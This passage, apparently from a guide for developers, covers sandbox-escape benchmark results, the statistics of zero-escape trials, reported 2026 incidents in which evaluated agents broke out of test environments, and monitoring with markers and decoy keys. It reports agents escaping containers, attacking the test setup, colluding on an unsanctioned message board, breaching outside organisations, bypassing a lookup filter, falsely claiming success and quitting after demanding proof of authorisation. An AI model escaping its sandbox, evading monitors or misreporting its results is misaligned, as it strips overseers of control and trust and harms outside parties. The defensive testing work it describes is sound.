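Some failed trials reflect the model's behaviour more than the container's security. GPT-5.2 gave up before using its budget in 92% of its failed trials, often after asking for proof of authorisation. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 87% of its failed trials, so the benchmark checks for the secret string instead of relying on the model's claim. A tester who reads only the agent's final message could mistake a failure for a success, or the reverse.

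During development, the models also found four unplanned ways to reach the string. Two used default logins on the surrounding virtual machine, which the container could reach over the network. The other two used a kernel flaw other than the intended one. The researchers closed these routes, but testers should expect the model to attack the test setup as well as the sandbox.

### The later runs

Stronger models appeared within two months, and Marchand and colleagues tested several of them with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario, including the five that the best of the nine earlier models had failed to escape. It had 40 times the original token budget, so the improvement doesn't come from the model alone.

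Mythos Preview still failed in 14 of its 90 trials. In all 14, its attack crashed the sandbox and left it unable to run commands. Such crashes also accounted for 47% to 65% of the failures of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The researchers count them as failed escapes because a crash in a real deployment would end the attempt and attract attention.

The public scenarios can therefore no longer separate the strongest models, though the researchers keep a private set. The results also don't measure the chance of escape from a well-configured container with current software, because every scenario had a known way out and nobody was monitoring. The benchmark didn't test bubblewrap or Seatbelt. It does show that a capable model will usually find a common configuration mistake, and Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

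### What no escape in 100 trials proves

Suppose the developer has an agent attack her sandbox 100 times and it never gets out. If every trial has the same chance of escape *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 100 trials this gives 2.95%, and 3/*n* is a good approximation when *n* is large.

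| Trials without an escape | 95% upper bound per trial |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An upper bound of 3% on the escape rate is weak for a sandbox that runs every day. If the true rate were 2.95%, the next 100 trials would have a 95% chance of at least one escape.

The assumption that trials are independent is also doubtful. A model brings the same knowledge and habits to every trial, so it may overlook the same flaw each time. Opus 4.5 had no success in 25 trials on the five hardest scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 11% on its success rate at that budget, but Mythos Preview showed that all five could be escaped.

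An adaptive attacker violates the assumption more severely. He changes his method after each failure and can repeat it once it succeeds, so *p* may be near zero for 100 attempts and near one from then on. Marchand and colleagues warn that observing no escape at one token budget doesn't rule out a flaw.

A calculation shows how little 100 clean trials may prove. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that her sandbox has a flaw which the test agent would exploit in 1% of trials. If the flaw exists, the chance of no escape is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Her estimate should then fall from 10% to

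0.1 × 0.37 / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9) ≈ 4%.

For a flaw that this agent can't find at all, it should stay at 10%.

One attempt by each route is normally enough for the marker tests, because a rule that blocks opening a file has the same result each time under the same conditions. Trying more routes matters more than repeating an attempt, as Hickey's file-reading tool showed.

### The incidents of 2026

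SandboxEscapeBench measures what models can do when told to escape. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic crossed real boundaries during evaluations.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published its investigation in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation scored them.

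The boundary between the agents and the internet failed, and so did the one between the agents themselves. A fixed list of marker tests would probably have missed the chain of flaws that Prasakis says the agents used to get out, but it might have exposed a path between the agents. Anyone who runs several sandboxes at once should therefore plant a marker in one and try to read it from another.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious package created by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The package was on PyPI, a public registry, so the boundary that failed was between the test environment and the outside network. Trying to connect to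 a marker server from inside the test environment before each run would probably have revealed the open internet access.

In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on name lookups and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run.

### What monitoring adds

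Monitoring can limit the damage from an escape by helping operators stop it sooner. The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

If the developer leaves her markers in place after testing, the proxy can check the traffic it decrypts for their text and raise an alarm when it finds a match. She can also plant a decoy cloud key that gives access to nothing and triggers an alert when used. Ordinary work is unlikely to involve either, so false alarms should be rare. A sudden sandbox crash is also worth investigating, because the models in SandboxEscapeBench often broke their sandboxes.

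Logs can also show whether anyone used a gap before it was fixed. After Hickey found that the file-reading tool was outside the sandbox, he searched 278 recorded sessions from one part of his study and found no attempt to read a forbidden path with it. He cautions that this doesn't show the files were protected. In another session, the log recorded only that the tool hadn't blocked a read. Only the full transcript showed that the file didn't exist and the agent had received nothing. Logs are therefore more useful when they record what the program received as well as what it requested.

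The log has to be outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit it, and the check shouldn't depend on the agent's account of its work. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes an audit that compares each finished run with access and data-leak rules that the agents never saw. This audit is better suited to evaluating agents than to protecting a laptop they run on, because it finds violations only after the run has ended.

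The experiment with decoy keys in container images suggests that even a quick alert may be too slow for stolen keys if a person has to read it. The launcher should therefore stop the sandbox and close the proxy's connections automatically when a marker appears. The developer can then replace every key the agent could have reached.
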